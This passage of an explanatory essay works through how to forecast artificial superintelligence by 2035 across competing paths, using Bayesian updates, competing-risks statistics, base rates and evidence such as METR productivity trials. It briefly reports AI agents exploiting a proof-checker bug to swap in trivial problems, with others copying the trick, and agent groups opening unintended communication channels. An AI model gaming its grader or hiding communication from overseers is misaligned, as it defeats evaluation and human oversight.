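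The strength of the common cause matters a lot. Suppose no route could deliver ASI by 2035 in a hard world, while the probabilities in an easy world were 80%, 40% and 20%. The averages would still be 40%, 20% and 10%, but the total would be 45.2% and r only 8.7%. A forecaster who thinks a lasting worldwide ban is about as likely as not should get figures close to these.

A stall in one path can also help another through **substitution**, the movement of effort from the stalled path to others. Genewein and colleagues say researchers may pursue new paradigms more intensely if scaling hits a ceiling, and they think true paradigm shifts are likely to come in response to such a ceiling.

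Suppose that B has a 30% chance if A fails, because people and money move to it, but only 5% if A succeeds, because hardly anyone bothers with it. B's path probability is still 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. If C remains independent at 10%, then

r = 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37%

total = 0.4 + 0.6 × 37% = 62.2%

The DeepMind remark supports the direction of this effect but not its size, and it is a judgment about the future that isn't based on a count of past cases. It is still plausible, because the large AI companies employ researchers and own computers that they could turn to another method. The effect also depends on when scaling stalls. A visible stall in 2028 would leave researchers about seven years to find and develop something else, while one in 2034 would leave them almost no time. Investors might also respond to a stall by leaving AI, in which case the failure of A would make B less likely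 to succeed.

| Assumption | Total | Chance without A (r) |
|---|---|---|
| B and C deliver only where A does | 40% | 0% |
| Common cause, as above | 53.9% | 23.2% |
| Independence | 56.8% | 28% |
| Substitution, as above | 62.2% | 37% |
| No two paths deliver in the same future | 70% | 50% |

The total differs by about 8 points between the common-cause and substitution figures, while r differs by about 14. Two forecasters could therefore report similar totals and still disagree a good deal about what a failure of scaling would mean.

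Both effects are probably real. If the forecaster thinks the two models are equally likely to be right, she can average them, which gives a total of about 58% and an r of about 30%. These are close to the figures for independence, so assuming independence may be a tolerable approximation even for someone who thinks the paths are dependent. This approximation only works if the two effects are of similar size. Someone who expects strict international regulation, or expects investors to pull out after a stall, should use a lower r.

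The history of technology is unlikely to settle the question, because it mostly shows which method succeeded first and when. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) restates Tsiatis's 1975 result that quite different relations between the possible causes of an event can produce exactly the same record of first events. Without further assumptions, no amount of such data is enough to determine how the causes depend on each other. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) adds that the limits one can calculate without assumptions are wide, and that nobody can test the assumptions that would narrow them.

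The forecaster's range of 40% to 70% is wide for the same reason. She would learn more from records of where researchers and money went after earlier methods stalled, because they show substitution directly. She would still have to judge whether AI in the 2030s will be similar to those earlier cases.

### Which path arrives first

First-arrival shares divide the total probability of superintelligence according to which path gets there first. A path's share is easy to confuse with the probability that the path gets there at all, but the share is smaller whenever another path might get there first.

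Medical statistics uses the same two probabilities. A patient with heart disease and cancer has some chance of dying of cancer within ten years, allowing for the possibility that heart disease kills her first. She also has a chance of dying of cancer in that time if nothing else could kill her. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) calls these the risk without and with the elimination of competing events. The first corresponds to a path's chance of arriving first, and the second to its path probability. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* explains how statisticians estimate the second from the death rate for each cause. They have to assume that the causes are independent, and if that assumption is false, the result can't be interpreted as a probability.

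To turn path probabilities into first-arrival shares, the forecaster needs an assumption about timing. The simplest is that each path has a constant yearly rate of success for as long as it has not yet succeeded. Her forecast covers nine years, from the start of 2027 to the end of 2035. A path with probability p then has the rate

yearly rate = −ln(1 − p) / 9

where ln is the natural logarithm. For A this is −ln(0.6) / 9, or about 0.057. At any moment, the chance that the next success comes from A is A's part of the combined rate. If the paths are independent, therefore,

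first-arrival share = total × path's rate / sum of all the rates

| Path | Path probability | Yearly rate | First-arrival share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.057 | 34.6% |
| B | 20% | 0.025 | 15.1% |
| C | 10% | 0.012 | 7.1% |
| At least one | 56.8% | 0.093 | 56.8% |

The timing assumption affects the shares but not the total. If A could produce superintelligence only in the last months of 2035, when B or C might already have done so, its share would fall towards 28.8%. If A could do so only in 2027, its share would rise towards 40%. A new kind of method will presumably need some years of development before it can compete, so assuming constant rates probably understates A's share.

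If path A drops out, the probability of ASI falls from 56.8% to 28%, assuming the paths are independent. Subtracting A's first-arrival share of 34.6 points would give 22.2%, which is too low. The 5.8-point difference is the probability that A would have come first but B or C would have followed before the deadline, so ASI would still arrive in time without A.

Demographers know this effect from the study of mortality. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, asked what would happen if cancer were cured. At first, deaths in the United States would fall by the number of cancer deaths. Deaths from other causes would soon rise, because people saved from cancer would later die of something else, and the net effect in the long run would be relatively small.

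The parallel with ASI is imperfect because everybody dies eventually, but a future without A might not produce ASI by 2035, or ever. Other paths therefore replace only part of A's share, though they replace more of it when the deadline is later.

Such calculations usually set the rate for one cause to zero and leave the other rates unchanged. *The decline of ‘Deaths of Despair’ in Italy* does this to estimate how much longer people would live without a given cause of death, and states that the method must assume independence. The forecaster's 28% depends on the same assumption.

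If the paths share a common cause, the reason A is missing also matters. Suppose, in the example with easy and hard worlds, that a government bans very large training runs for reasons unrelated to B or C. The ban gives no information about which kind of world she is in, so the chance of ASI from B or C is 27.5%, the plain average of 40.5% and 14.5%. If A instead fails after a fair trial, a hard world becomes more likely and the chance is 23.2%.

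### A base rate for the unlisted path

The 10% for C is the hardest of the three figures to defend because part of it belongs to the unlisted path, and nobody can study the prospects of an unidentified method. The forecaster can at least start from a *base rate*, the frequency with which comparable efforts have succeeded.

Davidson estimated the probability of AGI by imagining someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year she hears how much work and computation went into the research, and that AGI has not arrived. He asked what probability she should give to AGI arriving by a later date.

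He treats each year of research as a trial that might have succeeded. The classic method for such a series is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next year is 1 / (n + 2). The rule gives absurdly high probabilities at the start of the series. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that researchers in 1956 would have had to assign a 50% probability to AGI within a year and 91% to AGI within ten years.

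Davidson's *semi-informative priors* correct this by bringing in some general knowledge of how long ambitious research takes. His formula is

chance of success next year = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success in the first year, n is the number of failed years so far, and v is the number of "virtual successes", which controls how fast failures lower the estimate. In Epoch AI's example, the first-year chance is 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson mostly sets v to 1.

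To choose N, he looked at groups of comparable cases, such as technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and famous mathematical conjectures. He favours a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, and calls all the arguments behind this range fairly weak. (Epoch AI's summary gives 4% as his best guess for the first-year chance. In Davidson's report, 4% is the chance of AGI by 2036 that results from starting at 1/300.)

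When v is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m years simplifies to

m / (N + n + m − 1)

If nobody builds AGI before 2027, there will have been about 70 failed years since 1956. With N at 300, the chance of success in the nine years to the end of 2035 is

9 / (300 + 70 + 9 − 1) = 9 / 378 = 2.4%

Seventy years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. If the forecaster thinks 2.4% is too low, she mainly disagrees with the first-year chance of 1/300. A first-year chance of 1/100 would give 5.1%, and 1/1000 would give 0.8%.

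The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. When Davidson counted growth in research effort or in computation instead of calendar years, his estimates for 2036 rose by a factor of two to four, because both inputs were growing fast. The same factor would raise 2.4% to between about 5% and 10%, but this is only a rough guide, since he derived the factor for forecasts made in 2021.

The probability of developing AGI in the first year of trying, 1/N, can be calculated from success rates over longer periods. In an example that Davidson made up, a quarter of hard problems in computer science are solved within 20 years of effort. Setting 20 / (N + 19) equal to 25% gives N = 61. A reader's comment under *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong rejects the whole approach because AGI has no clear-cut "first trial", and so no sensible probability of succeeding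 at one. That objection would be serious if forecasters had to estimate the probability directly. They still have to decide which past efforts resemble the search for AGI, and reasonable people will choose differently.

Davidson acknowledges that a larger weakness of his method is that it leaves out all evidence about how close researchers are to AGI, which some people consider the most important evidence. This makes it a poor way to estimate A, because companies steadily publish results about present AI methods. The omission matters less for an AI method that nobody has thought of, because there is much less evidence to leave out.

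The 2.4% still needs adjusting before it can serve as an estimate for the unlisted path. It covers AGI by any route, including A and B, and ASI is harder to reach than AGI, which both suggest a lower figure. But far more people are looking for new methods now than in most of the past seventy years, which suggests a higher one. A probability between 1% and 5% seems defensible for the unlisted path by 2035. If the forecaster keeps C at 10%, at least half of that has to come from routes she can name, such as collectives of AI agents.

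## Deciding which paths a piece of evidence bears on

The forecaster puts the probability of ASI by the end of 2035 at 40% through path A (present methods scaled up), 20% through path B (a new kind of method) and 10% through path C (every other route). To decide which of these figures to change when news arrives, she can ask, for each path, whether the news would be just as likely if the path delivered ASI by then as if it didn't. If so, the likelihood ratio for that path is 1 and she leaves its probability unchanged.

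Suppose a laboratory works out how to scan a mouse brain in a week. This is evidence for whole brain emulation, and so for C, but the likelihood ratio for A is about 1.

The subject of a news story is a poor guide to which paths it bears on. When a company releases a slightly better language model on schedule, the news is about A, but companies would do this in nearly every future, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A sharp rise in interest rates could lower the probability of A by making data centres more expensive to build, even though it has nothing to do with AI research.

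### Estimating the ratio

In an invented example, one leading company trains a model with ten times the computation of its last one, and the new model is hardly better. To find the ratio for A, the forecaster imagines that present methods do produce ASI by 2035, perhaps at another company in 2033, and estimates how often a disappointment like this would happen along the way. She says 30%, because failed training runs are presumably common even when a method eventually works.

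She then makes a separate estimate for the case where A does not deliver by 2035. In some of these futures scaling never leads to ASI, and she gives the disappointment a 75% chance. In others scaling succeeds too late, say in 2037, and she gives the disappointment a 45% chance. If she thinks these two kinds of future are equally likely, the average is 60%. The likelihood ratio is 30 / 60 = 0.5, which lowers her probability for A from 40% to 25%.

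She needs both estimates to tell how strongly a disappointing result counts against A. If disappointment were 60% likely when scaling was failing and 55% likely when it was succeeding, the ratio would be 0.92 and she would learn very little from the result.

| Chance of the disappointment if A delivers | Chance if A does not deliver | Likelihood ratio | A after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 0.50 | 25% |
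| 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 18% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 31% |
| 30% | 50% | 0.60 | 29% |
| 30% | 70% | 0.43 | 22% |

An error of ten points changes the ratio more when it is in the smaller of the two probabilities. Errors matter most for rare events, where changing an estimate from 2% to 4% doubles or halves the ratio. So it is worth trying several plausible pairs of estimates. If some give a ratio above 1 and others a ratio below 1, the forecaster doesn't know whether the evidence raises or lowers the path's probability and has little reason to change it.

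The two estimates also imply that the overall chance of the news was 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 60% = 48%. If she would have called such a disappointment very unlikely the week before, at least one of her estimates is wrong.

She should also consider how the news reached her. Companies have more reason to announce successes than failures, so an announced success is fairly likely even if a path is going badly. This brings the announcement's likelihood ratio closer to 1.

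If the paths share a common cause, the forecaster can ask whether she would learn anything about B from the news if she already knew whether A delivers. If not, she gives B a ratio of 1, even though the news may still change B's probability indirectly. In the example with easy and hard worlds, a disappointing run with no direct bearing on B still lowers it from 20% to just under 19%, because it makes a hard world more likely. The chance without A, r, already accounts for this link, so giving B its own ratio for the same effect would count it twice.

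### Bottlenecks and the paths they touch

Genewein and colleagues describe seven obstacles that might slow progress from AGI to ASI, and factors that might counter each one. They also list the most plausible frictions for each of their pathways. For instance, they place the shortage of training data under scaling and the growing difficulty of research under paradigm shifts. The forecaster can sort the obstacles by her own paths similarly, although some placements require judgment. For path C, she considers only collectives of AI agents.

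| If this proves serious | A: present methods | B: a new method | C: collectives of agents | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data wall: suitable training data runs out | Lower | Little direct change | Little direct change | Synthetic data, simulations, self-play, methods that need less data |
| Resource demand: money, chips and energy cannot keep up | Lower | Slightly lower | Lower | Income from AI, greater efficiency, large-scale construction |
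| Insufficient paradigm: large pretrained neural networks cannot reach AGI | Lower | Little direct change | Lower, if the agents are such networks | Further research, perhaps with help from AI |
| Research gets harder | Slightly lower | Lower | Slightly lower | AI that makes research more efficient |
| Abstraction barrier: AI cannot form new concepts | Lower | Little direct change | Slightly lower | Large collectives, learning through interaction |
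| Evaluation problem: nobody can measure superhuman general ability well enough to keep improving it | Lower | Lower | Lower | AI that creates tests or helps human reviewers |
| Deliberate slowdown | Lower | Lower | Lower | Economic and political pressure, rivalry between countries |

Where an obstacle hurts only A, substitution may also raise B, but the forecaster allows for that in r.

Her 40% for A should already allow for the bottlenecks she knew about, including a shortage of training data. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. New evidence on whether the countermeasures work could change her estimate. Models tend to stop improving or get worse when researchers train them repeatedly on their own output without filtering or improving it. Another such result would be unsurprising whether or not A succeeds, so it would be little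 reason to lower A. She would have good reason to raise A if a company let a model spend extra computation on its answers, trained the next model on the improved answers, and saw gains over several rounds on a wide range of tasks. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go through a similar cycle.

Evidence that research is getting harder also matters less if something can offset the difficulty. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computation, which combines better hardware, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after a little over a year. A fall in output per human researcher might then mean little for B. But artificial researchers still have to wait for experiments, so longer or more expensive experiments would be a better reason to lower B.

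The abstraction barrier is the hardest of these obstacles to test. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, hypothesizes that AI trained mainly on human concepts can recombine them but cannot derive new ones from raw data. The report's example is a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. It seems very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism.

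People who disagree about this barrier will classify the recent proofs in mathematics differently. Genewein and colleagues say that AI's achievements so far, including the automated proof of new theorems, mostly explore concepts that people supplied. On that view, a system could prove a famous conjecture even if the barrier is real, so the proof would hardly count against the barrier. Someone who thinks that difficult proofs require new concepts would count the same proof as strong evidence that the barrier does not exist. The two sides could narrow their disagreement by examining the proof. A long argument built from known techniques would support the view that the system only explored existing concepts, while a new idea that mathematicians went on to use elsewhere would suggest that the proof did require a new concept.

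The evaluation problem affects every path because it affects recursive improvement, which could speed up all of them. An automated process for improving AI needs a reliable score to optimize. In one case study that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. If this kept happening as graders improved, the forecaster should expect less from automated research and lower the probability of each path that relies on it.

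### When AI slowed programmers down

The result of a 2025 METR trial is easy to apply to the wrong claim. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 programmers 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. When they could use AI, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

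The tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, while economics experts had predicted a reduction of 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the programmers knew them. They warn that AI may well help people on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that later models could speed up the same programmers on the same projects.

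The trial is therefore strong evidence about one set of tools in one setting, but much weaker evidence about A. Even if scaling were going to produce ASI in 2033, the tools of early 2025 could still have slowed these programmers down. The forecaster might give such a result a 30% chance if A produces ASI and a 35% chance if it does not, a ratio of 0.86 that lowers the probability of A from 40% to 36%. The trial is also evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research, which affects the other paths. That evidence is weak, because maintaining a million lines of familiar code is not much like inventing a training method.

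After the trial, the programmers still thought that AI had saved them 20% of their time. METR (2025) said that people's poor judgment of the speedup was a much more robust finding than the slowdown. This finding doesn't bear directly on any of the forecaster's paths, but it makes programmers' reports that AI makes them much faster weaker evidence, because they might say so even if it slowed them down.

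METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools. According to METR (2026), ten programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, and 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less. Both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. This problem grew as the tools became more popular, so the data left out many of the cases in which AI probably helps most. METR thinks the programmers were probably getting more help from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. A forecaster who had lowered A after the first trial had reason to undo some of the change.

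In a progress report, METR (2025) called the original result a snapshot of early-2025 AI, but thought the method was a promising way to get early warning that AI was automating AI research. A more direct measure is how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies, which METR examined at Anthropic in November 2026.

### What GPT-5 was evidence of

Companies improve language models in at least two ways, and either can succeed without the other. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, considers the gains from each separately.

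Greenblatt had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might make progress unusually fast in 2025. Progress was faster than the historical rate, but it did not include the very large jumps he had considered plausible. The length of software tasks that models could complete half the time was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record. He also judged that pretraining was giving weaker returns than before. GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better pretrained model, which he took as some evidence that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning.

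At the start of 2025, one forecaster gave AI a 25% chance of being able to automate all AI research and development by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. He later lowered these to about 15% and 45%. By Bayes' rule, the year's evidence had a likelihood ratio of 0.53 for the earlier date and 0.82 for the later one. The evidence counted less against the later date because slower progress might still reach the goal by then. A forecaster who borrows somebody else's ratio should therefore check that it applies to the same date as well as the same event.

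Pretraining and reinforcement learning both belong to her path A. If she had estimated them separately, weak returns from pretraining would lower one part of A and leave the other nearly unchanged. But the two are partly linked. Greenblatt thought that reinforcement learning might bring diminishing returns if the pretrained model stayed the same.

He added that most of the futures in which AI automates AI research before 2028 now seemed to need a fairly large breakthrough. Breakthroughs had become a larger share of a smaller total probability because steady progress with known methods seemed less likely to be fast enough. This does not make a breakthrough more likely, so raising B for this reason would be a mistake.

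A reader commenting on the post asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of a single release. OpenAI might have wanted a small, cheap model to put pressure on its rivals' prices, or one that did not alarm the public. An unimpressive GPT-5 would then have been nearly as likely if A were on course as if it were in trouble. The objection is weaker against Greenblatt's argument as a whole, because he also relied on the year's other models.

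Later measurements suggest that he underestimated progress. He predicted that task length would double about every 170 days, so that models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. If a month is about 167 working hours, that implies tasks of roughly 25 minutes in August 2025 and an hour and a quarter by May 2026. METR's figure for the Mythos preview that May was more than twice as long. This comparison is rough and covers only software tasks, but if the forecaster lowered A because of GPT-5, it gives her a reason to reverse at least part of that change.

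### Shortages and pauses

Whether a shortage of chips or electricity is evidence against A depends on its cause. When AI systems earn a lot of money, companies compete for chips and prices rise. That kind of shortage may be at least as likely if A delivers as if it does not, so its ratio could be above 1. A fall in chip production, or a delay of several years in connecting data centres to the grid, is better evidence against A.

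A lasting shortage would also hurt collectives, which need computation for every agent they run. It would probably hurt B too, but less. Genewein and colleagues warn that researchers may recognise a better paradigm only after testing it at large scale, which takes money and computation. They also point out that moving data between chips and memory can become the limiting factor in large systems. In that case, A could slow down even if chips were plentiful.

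Training pauses are harder to classify. If a laboratory stops training its best models after a safety incident, the news is evidence about both what the models can do and how people respond. Genewein and colleagues describe incidents in which groups of agents, given goals and an automated grader, began to coordinate and sometimes opened unintended communication channels. Such behaviour may be more likely if present methods are close to very capable AI, so it would favour A. If the pause led to wider restrictions, it might act as a common cause and lower the probability of every path.

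A pause of a few weeks at one company should have a ratio close to 1 for a 2035 deadline. Other companies can continue, and Genewein and colleagues think competition between companies and countries may override pressure to slow down. They add that if countries adopt different rules, development may move to those with weaker oversight. A binding agreement among the major powers would be much stronger evidence. The forecaster can estimate the ratio for the incident that prompted the pause, then the ratio for the pause given the incident, so that she doesn't count the same danger twice.

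### One laboratory, one benchmark

Forecasters often mistakenly treat one laboratory's result as if it described a whole path. Path A needs only one company to succeed, so it can still deliver ASI if many others fail. The disappointment at a single company had a ratio of 0.5, while a stall at all the leading companies might have a 10% chance if A delivers and a 50% chance if it does not, a ratio of 0.2. If a second company also fails, the forecaster should ask whether it tried the same thing as the first for the same reason. If both ran out of the same kind of data, their failures are not independent tests of scaling.

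Success works differently, because one company's success can show that a method works. But the method may not belong to the path the company usually follows. If a system built on new principles beats every language model at a test of general reasoning, the result favours B, even if a company known for language models built it.

Benchmark scores need similar care. Genewein and colleagues note that models quickly approach human level on many demanding tests, and see a need for tests that measure true generalization, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles and their successors. A steep rise on such a test would be better evidence for A than another good score in a familiar field, but the forecaster should still find out how the company achieved it. If the model needed software that engineers had written for that test, the result might be weak evidence of its ability elsewhere. Some apparent jumps in ability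 also come from the way a test is scored. If only complete answers earn points, a model that improves steadily at each step of a problem can appear to improve suddenly.

### Choosing indicators in advance

A forecaster can more easily judge evidence fairly before she knows how it will turn out. She can write down a future event, its probability, and what she would believe about each path if it did or did not happen. *Conditional trees* are a systematic way to find such events. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested the method for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Conditional Trees* (2024). They asked experts to produce simplified Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked questions in which the answer to one changes the probabilities of others.

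Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of forecasting questions based on the study, says the study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalist forecasters. Their "ultimate question" was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The study identified four nearer-term questions as the most informative about the ultimate question. Metaculus invites users to forecast the ultimate question assuming each possible answer to each of the four.

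Those four indicators may not be useful to someone forecasting ASI, because a question about safety rules could greatly change her view of extinction while barely changing her view of A. The procedure is easier to reuse. The forecaster starts with A, asks what she might see by the end of 2028 that would change her mind about it, and writes down her conditional probabilities. Then, for each possible answer, she asks what she would want to know next.

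*CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models come up with informative questions, scores them by their *value of information*, meaning how far the answers shift belief about the ultimate question. It relies on a rule that is also a useful check on the forecaster's figures:

belief now = chance of yes × belief after yes + chance of no × belief after no

In the example of the disappointing training run, the chance of yes is 48%. A would fall from 40% to 25% after yes and rise to 54% after no, and the weighted average is still 40%. A simple measure of the indicator's value is the average size of the change, which is 0.48 × 15 + 0.52 × 14, or about 14 percentage points.

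A more dramatic indicator can be less informative. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether an AI system could discover general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s. Suppose the forecaster gives present methods a 2% chance of passing such a test by the end of 2028, and would raise A to 90% if they passed and lower it only to 39% if they failed. The average size of the change is about 2 points. The test is still worth watching for, but she will probably learn more from the ordinary training run.

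This measure depends on her own conditional probabilities, so if those are wrong, she may choose poor indicators and think them excellent. *CruxBench* instead uses data from a forecasting platform, comparing the belief before and after a question resolves. This shows how people actually reacted, but only to the answer that occurred, and other news that day could have contributed to the change.

A forecaster should calculate an indicator's value for each path separately. She might learn a good deal about how ASI would arrive from an event that lowers the probability of path A and raises that of path B, even if the total probability of ASI barely changes. It helps to have at least one indicator for each path, with a date by which she will know the result.

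The date matters because the absence of news is often evidence. Suppose researchers have a 60% chance of publishing a convincing early demonstration by the end of 2030 if B will lead to superintelligence by 2035, and a 20% chance of publishing an equally convincing one if it won't. If 2030 ends without such a demonstration, the likelihood ratio is 40 / 80 = 0.5, and the probability of B falls from 20% to 11%. A forecaster who reacts only to announcements would leave it at 20% until 2035.

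One month without a demonstration justifies only a small part of that reduction, since few would have appeared in a month anyway. Secrecy also weakens the evidence. Suppose companies were likely to hide a breakthrough, so that the chance of a public demonstration was only 30% even with B on course. The ratio would then be 70 / 80 = 0.875, and the probability of B would fall only to about 18%.

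## Updating the total when evidence tells against one path

Suppose two of the leading AI companies report that their largest training runs have produced models hardly better than the old ones. The forecaster thinks this had a 20% chance of happening if path A (present methods scaled up) delivers ASI by the end of 2035, and a 60% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for A is 1/3, so her odds for A fall from 0.667 to 0.222, and her probability from 40% to 18.2%. She still has to update her total, which was 56.8%. As before, all these figures are invented.

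### From the path to the total

Either A delivers ASI by the deadline or it doesn't. If it does, the probability of ASI is 100%. If it doesn't, the probability is the chance without A, r. The law of total probability says that the overall probability of an event is the average of its probabilities in the different cases, weighted by how likely each case is. If a is A's probability, then

total = a × 100% + (1 − a) × r = a + (1 − a) × r

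News about A alone changes a and gives no reason to change r. To update the total, the forecaster puts the new a into the equation and keeps the old r. With independent paths, r is 28%, so

new total = 18.2% + 81.8% × 28% = 41.1%

If she learned for certain that A could not deliver by 2035, a would be zero and the total would be r, or 28%.

The total falls by less than A does, because B or C would still deliver in some of the futures that A has lost. The exact relation is

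change in total = change in a × (1 − r)

A has lost 21.8 points, and 72% of that, or 15.7 points, comes off the total.

| | Independence | Common cause | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance without A (r) | 28% | 23.2% | 37% |
| Total before the news | 56.8% | 53.9% | 62.2% |
| Total after a ratio of 1/3 for A | 41.1% | 37.1% | 48.5% |
| Total if A is closed | 28% | 23.2% | 37% |

The value of r matters more as A gets weaker, so a rough guess at r can be good enough while A looks strong, but not after A stalls.

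The same equation works for the other paths, each with its own "chance without". If the paths are independent and B fails, the chance of ASI from A or C is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 46%. Evidence with a ratio of 0.5 for B would lower B from 20% to 11% and the total from 56.8% to 52%. Evidence with the same ratio for A would lower the total to 46%.

### The equivalent ratio for the total

The forecaster can also apply Bayes' rule directly to the total, but she needs a different likelihood ratio. Let L be the ratio for A, and let s be the probability that A delivers given that ASI arrives by the deadline:

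s = a / total = 0.4 / 0.568 = 0.704

If ASI arrives, there is a probability s that A delivers, and the news is then L times as likely as it would be if A failed. With probability 1 − s, ASI comes only from other paths, and the news is exactly as likely as in any other future where A fails. If ASI does not arrive, A has certainly failed. The ratio for the total is therefore

s × L + (1 − s) × 1 = 1 − s × (1 − L)

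With L at 1/3, this is 1 − 0.704 × 0.667 = 0.53, so her odds of ASI fall from 1.315 to 0.698, which is again a probability of 41.1%.

In the earlier example of two forecasters who disagreed about language models, L was 0.2, and s was 0.9 for one and 0.2 for the other. The formula gives the same ratios for their totals as before, 0.28 and 0.84.

Even the strongest evidence against A cannot lower the ratio for the total below 1 − s, which is about 0.30 here. This limit helps in checking other people's updates. If someone cuts their odds of ASI to a fifth and cites only a stall in scaling, they must have thought there was at least an 80% chance that scaling would produce ASI if anything did. Otherwise they have overreacted, or they took the stall as evidence against other paths too.

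### When r changes as well

The forecaster has learned only that A is less likely to succeed, not that it will fail. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for this kind of evidence, now called *Jeffrey's rule*. It divides the possibilities into cases, keeps the old probability of an event within each case, and averages these probabilities, weighting each by the new probability of its case. Her equation is Jeffrey's rule with two cases, "A delivers" and "A does not deliver".

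The rule is valid only if the evidence does not change the probabilities within the cases, a condition philosophers call *rigidity*. Ordinary updating, in which a person becomes certain of something, needs a similar condition. Jeffrey says in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that it is right only if the person fully believes the new proposition and its relevance to every other proposition has not changed. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) start from the principle that people should make their beliefs as accurate as they can. They show in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* that Jeffrey's rule violates this principle unless one assumes rigidity, and they describe another rule for situations without it.

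If the news changes r, the forecaster's simpler remedy is to estimate the new value and use it in her equation, which holds for any r. She only has to check r, because the probability of ASI given that A delivers is always 100%. To check it, she can use the earlier test for B and ask whether she would learn anything about B or C from the news if she already knew that A would fail.

Sometimes she would. Suppose the training runs disappointed because the companies could not get enough chips, and the shortage looks likely to last. Among the futures where A fails, she thinks such a shortage is half as likely if B or C delivers as if nothing does. The odds for r fall from 28/72 to half that, so r falls from 28% to 16.3%. If the ratio for A is still 1/3, the total is

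18.2% + 81.8% × 16.3% = 31.5%

This is almost 10 points lower than if the news had concerned A alone.

An early stall could also raise r by leading researchers to switch to other paths. Her original r averaged over every way A might miss the deadline. In some of those futures, A improves steadily but too slowly, so researchers have little reason to try anything else until it is too late. News of a stall in 2027 makes these futures less likely, so she should use a higher r unless she expects investors to give up on AI.

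### Three common errors

The easiest mistake is to apply the ratio for A to the total. Multiplying odds of 1.315 by 1/3 gives a probability of 30.5%, more than 10 points too low. This treats the disappointing training runs as counting equally against every path, which would be right only if s were 1, meaning no other path could lead to ASI without A.

Another mistake is to subtract A's probability from the total. If A closes, subtracting its 40 points leaves 16.8%, but the right answer is 28%. The missing 11.2 points (40% × 28%) are the futures in which A would have produced ASI but B or C would have too, so closing A does not prevent ASI in them. Subtracting only the 21.8 points that A lost in the example causes a smaller error of the same kind, giving 35% instead of 41.1%.

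The third mistake, in the opposite direction, is to lower A but share its lost weight among the other paths, so that the total stays at 56.8%. A forecaster might do this because she thinks of the paths as shares of a fixed total. It would be correct if she knew that ASI was coming and only wanted to know how, but disappointing training runs are also evidence about whether it is coming.

To keep the total at 56.8% after the news, she would need an r of 47%, or 56.8% if A closed. If she does believe r is that high, perhaps because she expects researchers to find a replacement quickly, her total before the news should have been higher than 56.8%. With an r of 56.8% it would have been 0.4 + 0.6 × 56.8% = 74%, and closing A would still have lowered it by 17 points. Evidence against A has to lower the total unless r is 100% or the news itself raises r.

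### Delay and closure

Bad news about a path often means it will take longer, not that it cannot work. The forecaster can account for a delay by recalculating A's probability with less time before the deadline.

Suppose a shortage of electricity means that A cannot deliver anything before 2030. Path A then has six years left instead of nine. If its yearly rate of success is constant, as in the calculation of first-arrival shares, its probability by the end of 2035 is

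1 − 0.6^(6/9) = 28.9%

With r at 28%, the total is 28.9% + 71.1% × 28% = 48.8%. A three-year delay lowers the total by 8 points, while closing A lowers it by almost 29.

The difference between delaying a path and closing it grows with the length of the forecast. If the same yearly rates continued to the end of 2045, the total would be 83%. The three-year delay would lower it only to about 80%, but closing A would lower it to 50%. A forecaster who publishes probabilities for several years should therefore not move them all by the same amount. A delay should lower the probabilities for near dates most, while a closure may lower those for later dates by more percentage points.

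She will rarely know at once whether a stall is a three-year delay or a permanent wall. If she thinks the two are equally likely, A's probability is the average of 28.9% and zero, or 14.4%, and the total is 38.4%. She can move A's probability towards 28.9% or zero when the next generation of models appears.

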